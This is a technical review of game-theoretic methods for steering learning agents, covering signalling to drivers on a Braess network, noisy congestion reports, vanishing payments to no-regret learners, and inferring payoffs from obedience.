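The designer in the experiment knows all the drivers' estimates. With 900 drivers, 93 signals and three routes, that is 251,100 numbers, which change as the drivers learn. Carissimo and colleagues call this designer "God-like" and accept that the assumption will not hold in practice. They point out that real recommendation services also model their users, though usually in groups. But a designer with only a model of a group would not know which colour makes one particular driver avoid the link.

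The designer benefits in two ways as drivers explore less. First, the algorithm predicts that drivers will take the route that looks best, so it makes fewer errors, and by the end it makes none. Second, drivers who have stopped exploring no longer test the link, so a false belief about it can last indefinitely.

In the example above, continued exploration could correct the driver's false belief about Cross. Suppose the driver who sees blue tries Cross while the others split evenly, and the trip takes 1.01. Over three such trips, the estimate for Cross falls from 1.65 to 1.59, 1.53 and then 1.48, which makes it look better than Up. With exploration fixed at 1%, a driver tries Cross by chance about once in 300 rounds, so three tries take about 900 uses of the same signal. If the designer uses all signals equally often, that is 2,700 rounds with 3 signals but about 84,000 with 93. False beliefs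 therefore last longer when there are many signals, because the driver gets less experience with each one. An experiment of 10,000 rounds is too short to show whether the even split would survive if drivers kept exploring.

Information about the other routes would be a more direct threat. In the simulations without signals, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax also let drivers learn from the travel times on routes they had not taken. When drivers learned from these times as quickly as from their own trips, the cycles disappeared. In a related result, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, learners who update all their estimates at the same speed learn to avoid dominated actions. A live traffic map could therefore undo the designer's work. Keeping drivers from using one would also be hard, because Carissimo, Nagler and Nax found that an individual always gained from the extra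 information, even though everyone did worse when all drivers had it.

The same simulations suggest that drivers would not keep the learning rates that suit the group. Average travel times were lowest when everyone had a learning rate of about 0.6, but if the others kept that rate, a single driver did best with about 0.01. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) found that faster learners gained more from new routes, both in a version of the Braess network with two starting points and in a model of the Amsterdam metro. The steering experiment used identical learners, so it does not show how well the algorithm works when learners differ.

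### Learners without regret

Carissimo and colleagues chose Q-learners because they suspect that signals cannot steer no-regret learners at all. They are right for this network. On road networks with very many drivers, vanishing regret leads to equilibrium travel times, whatever uninformative signals the drivers see. On this network, the same is true for any number of drivers, because switching to Cross never makes a driver slower. Each round in which crossing would have been faster therefore adds to the driver's regret, and no other round can reduce it. By contrast, 100 Q-learners held at the even split have a regret of 0.49 per round, almost a third of their travel time.

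The hypothesis is too strong as a claim about all games. The numbered cards in the stag hunt steer learners whose per-signal regret vanishes because the cards contain information about the stags. But Yorulmaz and colleagues showed that, for investors, even informative signals have limits.

### Is this manipulation?

Carissimo and colleagues write that the aim is to "trick" drivers into thinking the link is worse than it is. The drivers benefit, since each travels for 1.5 instead of 2. But the method works whether or not the designer's aim is good. A navigation company could use it to keep 90 drivers on Up and Down while 10 paying customers cross. The customers would then travel for 1.10 and the others for 1.55. Carissimo and colleagues say that their model should be "as alarming as it may be insightful", because more signals mean more control, and people already receive a lot of information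 from digital services.

They also propose a way to measure the problem when signals name routes. A recommendation is *aligned* if the driver has learned to follow it, which they treat as a sign of trust. It is *manipulative* if the designer makes it knowing that the driver has learned not to follow it. In tests with 100 drivers and three signals, the algorithm that ignored alignment generally gave the shortest travel times, but its recommendations were often misaligned. A second version that favored aligned recommendations usually gave longer travel times. But when drivers began with misaligned beliefs and explored more than 8% of the time, the second version gave both the shortest travel times and the best alignment.

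However, alignment is a poor measure of deception. A simpler example from the same work, without the link, shows why. Every driver starts with the same estimate of 1.5 for Up and Down, and chooses Up in a tie. The designer first tells everyone "Up". They all go Up, the trip takes 2, and Up now looks slightly worse to anyone who hears "Up". The designer then tells half of them "Up" and half "Down". Those told "Up" go Down, and those told "Down", who still face a tie, go Up. The drivers reach the best outcome in two rounds, with everyone doing the opposite of the recommendation. If the designer had started by telling everyone "Down", the drivers would have reached the same outcome with everyone obeying.

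Misalignment does no harm here because the drivers reach an equilibrium and have no false beliefs about it. On the Braess network, drivers could follow every recommendation and still be wrong about the link. A better test would be whether drivers would choose differently if they knew the travel times on all the routes.

### Spreading drivers out with noise

A designer can also move traffic away from equilibrium without knowing what each driver believes. Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, study drivers who choose between two roads by comparing the latest congestion reports. If all drivers get the same accurate report, they all pick the same road and congest it, then all switch to the other road in the next round. Mareček and colleagues call this flapping.

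In their main example, if a share $x$ of drivers takes road A, the costs are

$$c_A=1.2+x,\qquad c_B=1+\frac{1}{22\,(0.08+x)}.$$

When all drivers switch back and forth between the roads together, each driver's cost is 2.2 in one round and about 1.57 in the next. In equilibrium, about 8% take road A and every driver's cost is about 1.28. The average cost is lowest, about 1.21, when 20% take road A. As with the best outcome on the Braess network, this is not an equilibrium, because the cost is 1.40 for drivers on road A and 1.16 for the rest.

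The designer can solve this by adding separate random errors to the costs reported to each driver. The errors average zero, so the reports are truthful on average. Suppose 20% of drivers took road A in the last round, and the error in the difference between the two costs has a standard deviation of 0.3. About 21% of drivers then get a report that makes road A look cheaper, so the next round is also close to the optimum. In simulations with 40 drivers starting from the optimum, Mareček and colleagues found that this amount of noise gave the lowest cost in the next round. Over many rounds, lower noise still produced flapping, while a standard deviation of 0.6 kept traffic near the optimum, so stability required less accurate reports.

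This requires far less knowledge than steering Q-learners, but it relies on drivers who misjudge the roads because they react only to the latest report. A driver who averaged 25 reports would cut the error from 0.3 to 0.06, easily notice that road B was better by 0.24, and stop taking road A.

Differences between drivers can partly replace private noise. In a second scheme, Mareček and colleagues give everyone the same range of costs for each road. The range always contains the last true cost, but the designer chooses its position at random. If road A's range is 0.5 to 1.5 and road B's is 0.8 to 1.3, an optimist, who compares the lowest costs, takes A, and a pessimist, who compares the highest, takes B. With well-chosen widths, this scheme also brought average costs close to the minimum. The signals are never false, and drivers gain nothing by comparing them with each other.

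Mareček, Shorten and Yu later dropped the random draw, which they thought "may be difficult to justify in practice". In *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (2014), the designer announces the lowest and highest costs that occurred on each road in recent rounds. Simulations on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network gave considerably lower total travel times than the best known equilibrium for drivers with imperfect information. But most of the simulations capped each road's travel time at its value when the road is full, so they understate delays from overcrowding.

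## What do small payments add to recommendations?

Learners whose regret vanishes can ignore a recommendation forever if doing so doesn't lower their payoff. A designer can change that with payments. With unlimited money the designer could buy any outcome, so the question is how little is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment per round can shrink to zero while play converges to the best equilibrium. Some earlier schemes for leading players to a good outcome assumed that those who received advice would at first follow it even against their own interest. This result requires only that the players' regret vanishes.

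### What has to vanish

Suppose a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 lasts for $T$ rounds, and the designer wants the players to reach a particular pure Nash equilibrium $d$. In each round the designer offers each player a payment that depends on what everyone does. Payments lie between 0 and some cap $P$, so the designer cannot fine anyone. Players count the payments in their payoffs, and therefore in their regret. Each player's total regret is at most $(P+1)R(T)$, where $P+1$ is the most a player can earn in one round. The designer knows $R(T)$, which grows more slowly than $T$.

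Steering succeeds if two quantities go to zero as $T$ grows. One is the average payment that each player actually receives. The other is the distance between average play and the target,

$$\sum_a\big|z_T(a)-\mathbf 1[a=d]\big|,$$

where $z_T(a)$ is again the share of rounds with the combination $a$. This distance is twice the share of rounds in which someone departs from the target.

Only payments that players collect count towards the average, so the designer can offer large payments as long as players rarely qualify for them.

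### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an example with two users who each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. If both choose the same provider, each gets half the usual payoff.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

An outsider wants the users to choose different providers but cannot change the rules. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose Fast, and the second user 10 if both choose Slow. Fast is now better for the first user whatever the second does (13 against 4 if the second chooses Fast, 6 against 2 if the second chooses Slow). Slow is better for the second user whatever the first does (4 against 3 if the first chooses Fast, 12 against 6 if the first chooses Slow). The users therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing because neither promise's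 condition is met.

In general, the cheapest way to make a combination $z$ the best choice for every player costs

$$\sum_i\max_{x_i}\left[u_i(x_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z)\right]$$

per round. Each term is what a player could gain by leaving $z$ alone, so the price is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. Getting both drivers in Chicken to Yield would cost 1 per driver in every round. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would cost 8 per round and raise welfare only from 2 to 4.

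Payments that vanish on average can't steer learners outside the equilibria of the original game either. Since payments are never negative, a player's regret in the original game is at most their regret with payments included plus the payments they receive. If the average of each per round goes to zero, average play approaches the original game's set of coarse correlated equilibria.

### A bonus and a compensation

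Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that players avoid any action that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse. Vanishing regret does not guarantee this. If two actions pay the same against what the others actually do, a learner can choose either one forever. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus $\alpha$ to break ties. The payment to player $i$ is

- $\alpha$ if everyone plays the target,
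- $1+\alpha$ if player $i$ plays the target and somebody else does not,
- nothing if player $i$ does not play the target.

The target action $d_i$ is now strictly dominant, because it is better than any other action by at least $\alpha$ whatever the other players do. If they all play the target, $d_i$ was already a best reply, and the bonus puts it ahead by at least $\alpha$. If any of them departs from the target, $d_i$ earns at least $0+1+\alpha$, while any other action earns at most 1.

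This puts a limit on how often a learner can depart from the target. Let $\delta_i$ be the share of rounds in which player $i$ does so. Each of these rounds adds at least $\alpha$ to the player's regret for not having always played $d_i$. If $\alpha\le1$, the largest possible payment is at most 2, so

$$\alpha\,\delta_i\,T\le 3R(T).$$

With $n$ players, let $\varepsilon=4nR(T)/T$, which leaves some room to spare. The shares $\delta_i$ then add up to at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$, and so does the share of rounds in which anybody departs from the target. The distance from the target is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. Each player collects the bonus in at most every round and the compensation only when somebody else departs, so the average payment is at most

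$$\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

A larger bonus costs more when players obey, but a smaller one lets them disobey more often. The sum of these two effects is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$, where both the average payment and the distance are at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. For the many standard algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt T$, $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$ and both bounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

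#### The stag hunt with payments

For two hunters and a million rounds, with $R(T)=\sqrt T$, we get $\varepsilon=4\cdot2\cdot1000/1{,}000{,}000=0.008$, so the bonus is about 0.09 and both bounds are about 0.18. With payments included, a hunter earns the following amounts.

| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Hare | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Hunting Stag no longer depends on trusting the other hunter. The bounds guarantee that both hunt Stag in at least 91% of rounds, that welfare is at least 1.87 before payments, and that each hunter is paid at most 0.18 per round. To make these bounds ten times tighter, the designer needs 10,000 times as many rounds.

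These figures are pessimistic because they apply to every two-player game, including those where a player loses nothing by leaving the target equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a hunter already loses 0.4 by leaving the Stag equilibrium, so the designer can drop the bonus and pay only a compensation of 1 to a hunter who hunts Stag alone. Stag is then worth 1 and Hare 0.6 whatever the other hunter does. Each hunter's regret is at most $2\sqrt T=2000$, so each hunts Hare in at most 2000/0.4 = 5,000 of the million rounds. Since a hunter is compensated only when the other hunts Hare, each collects at most 5,000 in total. The general bound allows about 179,000.

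### Why a fixed budget fails

The total payment still has to grow with the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a coordination game, and the argument also works for the stag hunt.

Suppose the designer can spend at most $B$ in total. For the first $B^2$ rounds, the hunters play any equilibrium of the game with payments included. After that, they both hunt Hare whenever that is an equilibrium of this game, which it is unless the designer offers some hunter more than 0.6 to hunt Stag alone. In such a round, that hunter takes the offer and the other hunts Hare.

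The designer can afford fewer than $B/0.6$ of these rounds, and each adds at most $P+1$ to a hunter's regret. The other rounds add none, because the hunters play an equilibrium in them. Their total regret therefore stays below $(P+1)\cdot 2B$, and $B$ is less than $\sqrt T$ by the time these rounds begin. The hunters satisfy a regret bound of $R(T)=2\sqrt T$, yet they hunt Hare together in all but a finite number of rounds. With a budget of 600, for example, the designer can pay for fewer than 1,000 of these rounds, all after the first 360,000.

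By the same reasoning, if the designer assumes only that $R(T)=\sqrt T$, the budget needed in this game is of order $\sqrt T$. The hunters can wait out any budget below $0.6\sqrt T$, or 600 over a million rounds. The compensation without a bonus costs at most $5\sqrt T$ per hunter, or 10,000 for both over the same period. These bounds leave a wide range for the exact amount.

### Why some targets need recommendations

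A designer can steer hunters to Stag with payments alone, because each hunter plays a single action in the target equilibrium. If the best equilibrium requires players to randomize, payments alone can fail.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two players choose A or B. They get 1 each if they match and lose 1 each if they don't. A third player makes no choice but loses 10 whenever the other two match. Welfare is −8 after a match and −2 after a mismatch. In the best equilibrium, the two players toss separate fair coins and match half the time, so average welfare is −5.

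Suppose that in every round the players play an equilibrium of the game with payments, and choose a pure one if there is one. They then have no regret. Without payments they always match. For a mismatch to be a pure equilibrium, the designer must pay each player at least 2. If the payments instead leave no pure equilibrium, the players have to randomize, and checking the four combinations shows that the designer must pay one of them more than 2 after either mismatch. Every mismatch therefore costs the designer at least 2. Since the target requires a mismatch in half of all rounds, the average payment is at least 1.

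The designer can solve the problem with recommendations, by tossing two coins and privately telling each player A or B. If the other player obeys, A and B are equally good replies, so the obedience margin is zero and a small bonus for obeying settles the choice. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention another solution for a system administrator who runs the users' programs. The administrator can read the code and pay users for the coin toss itself.

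#### How a valid rule becomes a pure equilibrium

When the designer sends recommendations, each player chooses a plan for how to act after each one. A signalling rule is valid if it is an equilibrium for every player to use the plan "always obey", so obeying a valid rule is a pure equilibrium of a larger game whose actions are plans. The designer can therefore use payments to steer learners to any valid rule, including any Bayes correlated equilibrium if the designer sees the hidden state. Information design usually assumes that players will obey a valid rule, but payments give learners a reason to start obeying.

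The compensation has to be larger than before. A recommendation can be worth obeying on average even if it is a bad choice in some rounds, such as when a driver in Chicken Yields to a driver who also Yields. If the other players disobey in exactly the rounds where obeying would have been the better choice, obeying becomes the worse choice on average.

Suppose a player has seen a recommendation, and somebody else will disobey with probability $q$. If everyone else obeyed, obeying would be at least as good as any alternative. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, disobedience by others can lower the advantage of obeying by at most 2 in the rounds where it happens, from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1, and so by at most $2q$ on average. A compensation of 2 in those rounds adds exactly $2q$ back on average, and the bonus then leaves obeying ahead by at least $\alpha$.

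Monderer and Tennenholtz had already proposed such a promise for any correlated equilibrium. If no payoff is larger than $M$ in absolute value, they promise $2M+1$ to players who obey when somebody else doesn't. This can be too little. Suppose a player earns $M$ for matching the other's action and loses $M$ otherwise, and each player is independently told A or B with equal probability. If the other always plays B, a player told A could gain $2M$ by switching, but obeying earns the promised payment only when the other was told A, which is half the time. A promise of $4M+1$ is always enough, so their conclusion still holds.

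#### Buying a margin in Chicken

Payoffs in Chicken run from 0 to 7, so the compensation is 14. The best valid rule gives a welfare of 10.5, but a driver who sees Yield is indifferent between obeying and not. Over a million rounds with the same regret bound, the designer would offer a bonus of about 0.63, and each driver could collect up to 1.25 per round on average. That is large compared with the rule's welfare gain of 1.5 over a pure equilibrium.

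The three-card rule needs no bonus, because a driver already loses at least 0.5 by disobeying. With compensation alone, each driver disobeys in at most about 4% of rounds and collects at most 0.59 per round. This bound also shrinks faster, like $T^{-1/2}$ instead of $T^{-1/4}$. But the three-card rule lowers welfare by 0.5 in every round. A designer with few rounds or little money may prefer to build such a margin into the signals, while one with a very long horizon does better by paying a bonus.

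These results all require learners who consider "always obey" as an option. Vanishing per-signal regret is enough, but vanishing ordinary regret is not, even with a bonus.

### When the designer sees only the path of play

In a game with several stages, a player's strategy covers situations that may never come up. If the designer nevertheless sees every player's full strategy, for example because the players submit programs, a constant cap on payments is enough. With $x_i$ for player $i$'s strategy and $d$ for obedience by everyone, the payment is

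$$\alpha\,[\text{obeys}]+\big[u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big]-\min_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big].$$

The first bracket after the bonus replaces what the player earned with what the same strategy would have earned if everyone else had obeyed. The last term keeps the payment nonnegative, and the player cannot influence it. Each player therefore faces the same choice as in the target equilibrium, plus a bonus for obeying. The bounds again shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, though they grow with the number of ways the game can end.

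More often, the designer sees only what happened. Zhang and colleagues use a three-player stag hunt to show why this case is harder. Chance picks one of four cases with equal probability. In three of them, one hunter chooses alone and gets 0.5 for Hare or nothing for Stag, while the other two get nothing. In the fourth, the hunters choose in turn, starting with one picked at random. If anyone chooses Hare, the hunt ends immediately and everyone gets nothing. If all three choose Stag, each gets 1. A hunter making a choice does not know which case it is or whether others have already chosen.

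If all three always choose Stag, each expects a payoff of 1/4, and a hunter who switches to Hare expects 1/8. If all three always choose Hare, each expects 1/8, and a hunter who switches to Stag expects 0. Both are equilibria. To move the hunters away from the worse one, all-Hare, the designer has to offer at least one of them more than 1/8 on average for choosing Stag.

The designer could pay 0.5 or slightly more whenever a hunter who chooses alone picks Stag, but these payments would continue after everyone had learned to hunt Stag, because the path of play looks the same in both equilibria. There is only one path on which the designer can reward a hunter for choosing Stag and also see that the others do not choose it. On that path, the hunter goes first in the group hunt and picks Stag, and the next one picks Hare. This happens with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, so the payment has to be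 above (1/8)/(1/12) = 1.5. With $n$ hunters, it has to be above $n/2$. Any fixed cap on payments is therefore too low when there are enough hunters, even if they have no regret.

The solution is to let the cap grow with the number of rounds $T$. If everyone on the observed path obeyed, each player gets a small bonus $\alpha$. If somebody disobeyed, each player who did not disobey gets a large payment $P$. For regret of order $\sqrt T$, the bonus shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$ and $P$ grows like $T^{1/8}$.

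Obeying is not dominant under this rule, so the proof has to deal with what Zhang and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which each player's reason to obey may depend on the others already obeying. The large payment $P$ solves this problem. A player collects $P$ by obeying when somebody else disobeys, so low regret means that two players rarely disobey on the same path. When one player considers disobeying, the others are therefore behaving almost as they would in the target equilibrium. Disobeying gains nothing in that equilibrium, so the bonus makes it a loss.

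The designer can afford the large payments because disobedience becomes rare faster than $P$ grows. The share of rounds with disobedience shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ while $P$ grows like $T^{1/8}$, so the average cost of compensation per round shrinks like $T^{1/8}\cdot T^{-1/4}=T^{-1/8}$.

The guarantee is very slow. For the three-player hunt, which can end in 18 ways, the theorem with $R(T)=\sqrt T$ applies only after about seven billion rounds, when the bonus has fallen to 1. The designer would need more than $10^{18}$ rounds to guarantee an average payment of at most 0.18, the figure for the ordinary stag hunt after a million rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so the number of rounds actually needed may be far smaller.

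### Steering while the target is still being computed

A designer can compute the best rule with a linear program and then steer players to it. In a large game, solving the program takes far more work than one step of a learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the designer learn too. In each round, the designer picks a signalling rule $\mu$, pays the players as if they had full strategies in view, and then scores every rule by

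$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,u_0(\mu,d)-\sum_i\big[u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big].$$

Here $u_0$ is the designer's objective, such as welfare, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. A rule scores higher if it would give good results when everyone obeys. It scores lower the more each player would have gained under it by behaving as they just did while the others obeyed. The designer uses a no-regret algorithm to shift towards rules with higher scores.

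In Chicken, the designer might begin by telling both drivers to Yield, which gives a welfare of 12. Each driver gains 1 by Daring, so the drivers learn to Dare and the score of this rule falls. The designer then more often tells one driver to Dare, until neither driver gains by disobeying. The weight $\lambda$ must be large enough for validity to take priority over welfare. The designer does not know how large that is, so $\lambda$ grows with the number of rounds, which slows convergence. With regret of order $\sqrt T$ on both sides, the average payment, the distance from obedience and the shortfall from the best objective all shrink at the rate $T^{-1/6}$.

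One advantage of this method over computing the target first is that the designer doesn't need to know which deviations the players consider. If the drivers' software never Dares when told to Yield, the designer can safely recommend Yield to both and will learn to get the full 12. A linear program that guards against every possible deviation gets only 10.5.

| What the designer can see | Target | Average payment | Increase in rounds for a tenfold reduction |
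|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a one-stage game, or full strategies | Known | $T^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| Actions in a one-stage game, or full strategies | Computed during play | $T^{-1/6}$ | 1 million times |
| Only the path of a sequential game | Known | $T^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times |
| Only the path of a sequential game | Computed during play | Open problem | – |

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule for observed paths on four games: three-player poker with a tiny deck, a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff, Battleship on a two-by-two grid, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The learners used CFR+, a fast no-regret algorithm for sequential games. The designer computed the best target in advance for each of seven types of equilibrium and offered no payments in the first ten rounds.

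In the experiments, the designer fixed $P$ at one, two, four or eight times the range of payoffs in the game, rather than using the theorem's growing payments, which would have been extreme. The designer adjusted the bonus according to how far play still was from the target. The learners reached the best outcome in every game and for every type of equilibrium. Larger payments got them there faster but cost more.

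When the designer sent recommendations one decision at a time and used the smallest $P$, welfare in the passenger game rose from about 4.5 to about 6 within roughly 15 rounds. In the smuggling game, it rose from near zero to about 13 in around 50 rounds, but payments peaked at about 50, several times the welfare at stake. In poker, steering to one type of target took more than 6,000 rounds. Some runs of the passenger game ended within about three rounds, before payments began, so those learners needed no payments.

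These results suggest that the theoretical bounds are far too loose for at least one good learning algorithm. They are weaker evidence about slower learners, or about those that see only their own payoffs. Zhang and colleagues also used learners that see only the results of the actions they try, but in a separate test on a two-player sequential stag hunt, not in the main experiments.

### What the designer has to know and promise

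The designer needs to know the payoffs mainly to choose a target. In a one-stage game, the payments depend only on who played the target, and their size only on the range of payoffs. But if the designer is wrong about the payoffs and some player can gain $g$ by leaving the supposed equilibrium, the bonus has to exceed $g$, and the designer has to keep paying it for as long as the game lasts. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* shows that a designer can instead use payments to find out what the players want.

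The guarantee also depends on the designer's assumed bound on the players' regret. In the general calculation for two players and a million rounds, at most 9% of rounds are off target if that bound is correct. If the players' regret is ten times what the designer assumed, the limit rises to 89%, which guarantees almost nothing. Assuming a bound 100 times larger guards against this but makes the bonus ten times larger. A designer who knows the payoffs can measure the players' regret as they play and correct the bonus.

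When a player has private information, payments can be useless without recommendations. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, a player privately learns which of two situations holds, and should choose Up in the first and Down in the second. The designer sees only the action. The designer must pay at least 7 more for Up than for Down to make Up best in the first situation, and at least 1 more for Down than for Up to make Down best in the second. No payments can meet both conditions, but a designer who knows the situation can recommend the right action and pay the player for following the recommendation.

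The players must also believe the offers. Most of the money is promised for rounds in which somebody departs from the target, so a designer can save money immediately by refusing to pay in those rounds. But if learners find that hunting Stag alone earns nothing despite the offer, they go back to Hare. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe reliability as the outsider's only source of power.

Players who work together can exploit a designer who reliably pays. The two users of the fast and slow providers earn 10 in total if they choose as the designer wants. If both choose Fast, they earn 3 each and the designer pays the first user another 10, for a total of 16. The first user could pay the second to choose Fast. Separate no-regret learners would not keep this up, because the second user does better by choosing Slow, but two programs with the same owner might.

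Accidents are expensive for a similar reason. Suppose each hunter means to hunt Stag, but faulty equipment makes them hunt Hare in 1% of rounds. The other hunter then collects the compensation in about 1% of rounds, however long the game lasts. The designer's average payment levels off at about 0.01 per hunter instead of falling to zero.

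## What if the designer does not know the players' payoffs?

To find the best rule for Chicken, the designer had to know that a driver gains 1 by Daring if the other Yields and loses 2 if the other Dares. Designers seldom know such numbers. They usually see only what people do, and have to infer the payoffs while trying to influence play.

The designer cannot learn everything about payoffs from the players' behaviour, because a player's choice depends only on the payoff differences between that player's own actions. Suppose that in the stag hunt each hunter's payoff falls by 1 whenever the other hunts Stag, whatever the hunter does. Hunting Stag together now gives each hunter 0, while hunting Hare together still gives each 0.6. A hunter still loses 0.4 by leaving the Stag equilibrium and 0.6 by leaving the Hare equilibrium, so hunters behave as before and the same signalling rules are valid.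 But Hare is now the better equilibrium, and the designer cannot discover this by watching the hunters. A designer who wants high welfare therefore needs information about welfare from another source.

### Learning from obedience alone

Alanqary and colleagues study a designer who can only make recommendations. In each round the designer announces a signalling rule, privately recommends an action to each player, and sees what everyone does. The players judge each recommendation as if everyone else will obey, even when the rule is not valid. This is a strong assumption, since distrust of the other player was a major reason people disobeyed in the laboratory.

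What the designer can learn depends on how players choose their actions. Under *best-response feedback*, a player takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Under *quantal-response feedback*, a player may take any action at least as good as the recommended one, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\varphi}$. Here $\varphi$ is the gain from switching to that action, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the player responds to gains. If the designer keeps repeating a recommendation under quantal-response feedback, it eventually sees every such action.

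Best responses do not reveal every payoff difference. Suppose a player has three actions and the opponent plays Left or Right. The table gives the player's payoffs against Left and Right, in that order, for two different games.

| Action | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| B | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| C | 0, 4 | −3, 5 |

In both games, A is best if the chance of Right is below 1/4, C is best if it is above 3/4, and B is best in between. A player who always takes the best action therefore behaves identically in the two games. The altered game doubles the differences between B and C but leaves those between A and B unchanged, so it is not just a rescaled version of the original. A and C are equally good when the chance of Right is 1/2 in the original game and 7/12 in the altered one, but this difference doesn't affect the player's choice because B is better than both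 there.

The designer can tell the original game from the altered one by the players' quantal responses. Suppose the designer recommends C to a player under a rule that makes it 55% likely, given that recommendation, that the other player was told Right. In the original game, C is worth 2.2 and A is worth 1.8, so the player never switches to A. In the altered game, C is worth only 1.4, so the player sometimes switches.

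Alanqary and colleagues prove that, in almost every game without weakly dominated actions, quantal responses identify player $i$'s payoffs up to

$$v_i(a_i,a_{-i})=\lambda_i\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i})+t_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a positive number and $t_i$ depends only on what the others do. The proof compares two actions at a time. By changing the probabilities of the other players' recommendations, the designer can find where the player becomes indifferent between the two actions, which gives their payoff differences up to a scale factor. The scale factors for different pairs must agree, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

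The ambiguity under best responses does not affect which rules are valid, because validity depends only on when each recommended action is best, which is the same in both games. The ambiguity does affect how much a player gains by disobeying, and so how large a payment would prevent it.

To measure the payoff differences, the designer uses binary search. Suppose switching pays against one combination of the others' actions and loses against another. The designer varies the odds between these two combinations and halves the range of possible odds with each test. The whole procedure needs

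$$O\big(nmM\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

signalling rules, where $n$ is the number of players, $m$ is the largest number of actions any player has, $M$ is the number of combinations of actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the rescaled payoff differences. The $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

This counts rules, but the number of rounds can be much larger. To find out with probability $1-\delta$ whether a player with $m_i$ actions would ever switch to a particular one, the designer may have to repeat a recommendation $m_ie^{\beta D}\ln(1/\delta)$ times, where $D$ is the largest payoff difference. With three actions and 99% confidence, that is about 38 rounds if $\beta D=1$ and about 304,000 if $\beta D=10$. The number grows because players with a higher $\beta D$ may seldom choose anything but their best action, so their choices reveal very little about the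 other actions.

### Searching for a rule that players obey

A designer who only wants obedience does not need to learn all the payoffs. Alanqary and colleagues give a *cutting-plane* method that works under both kinds of feedback. The designer tracks the set of payoff differences consistent with past behaviour, picks a guess near the middle of the set, and uses a rule that would be valid if the guess were right. If everyone obeys, the designer keeps the rule. If someone disobeys, the designer removes from the set every guess under which disobeying would have been a mistake.

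Here is one round in Chicken. Let $g$ be what a driver gains by Daring against a driver who Yields, and $\ell$ what a driver loses by Daring against one who Dares. The true values are 1 and 2, but the designer guesses that $\ell=3g$. With both drivers told to Yield with probability $\alpha$, and each one-sided combination having probability $(1-\alpha)/2$, obedience requires

$$\alpha g\le\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\ell.$$

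Under the guess, $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.6, so the designer tries 0.6. A driver told to Yield now thinks there is a 75% chance that the other driver was told the same. Daring has an expected payoff of 5.25 and Yielding has 5, so the driver Dares. From this the designer learns that $0.6g\ge0.2\ell$, or $\ell\le3g$, and discards every guess with $\ell>3g$. This cut passes through the old guess, so it removes a large part of the set. If the other driver was told to Dare, the test also causes a crash.

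Suppose the next guess is $\ell=1.5g$. The designer then chooses $\alpha=3/7$, and both drivers obey. The method keeps this rule permanently, although $\alpha=1/2$ is also valid and would raise welfare from 10.29 to 10.5.

The designer's regret in this method is the players' total incentive to switch from the recommended actions to the ones they chose, weighted by how often those recommendations come up. Over $T$ rounds, it is $O(nM\log T)$. The bound grows slowly with $T$ because each cut either shrinks the set of guesses by a constant fraction or comes when the set is already so thin in the relevant direction that players gain very little by disobeying. However, $nM$ can be large, for example 10,240 for ten players with two actions each.

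Low regret here means that the players obey the designer's recommendations, even if welfare is low. In the stag hunt, if the designer starts by recommending Hare to both hunters, they will obey forever. Regret is zero, but welfare stays at 1.2 instead of 2.

### Learning payoffs by paying

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* assumes only that the players have vanishing regret for each signal. A designer who can pay the players therefore does not have to assume that they believe the announced rule or respond to it in a particular way.

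A designer cannot reliably infer a learner's payoffs by raising the payment for an action until the learner switches to it, because learners respond to their whole history. Suppose a designer pays 1 per round for A during 1,000 rounds and then 1 per round for B during the next 1,000. If the actions are otherwise worth the same, a learner who switches promptly earns 1,000 more than either fixed action would have earned. The learner's regret is −1,000, so it could then choose the worse action for many hundreds of rounds and still have no positive regret. During those rounds, its choices would not be reliable evidence of its payoffs.

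The solution is to treat learning as a zero-sum game, in which the designer tries to minimize the learner's total earnings and the learner tries to maximize them. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the designer chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, and the payments must average 1 across the actions. Earnings are lowest when all actions are worth the same with payments included, since otherwise the learner could choose a better one. The best payments therefore exactly cancel the differences in payoffs. To find them, the designer repeatedly lowers the payment for whatever the learner has just chosen:

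$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big[p^t-\eta x^t\big].$$

Here $p^t$ lists the payments in round $t$, $x^t$ lists the probabilities with which the learner chose each action, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted payments. The designer can make this update without knowing the payoffs. The average of no-regret play in a zero-sum game approaches equilibrium, so the designer can learn the payoff differences from the average payments.

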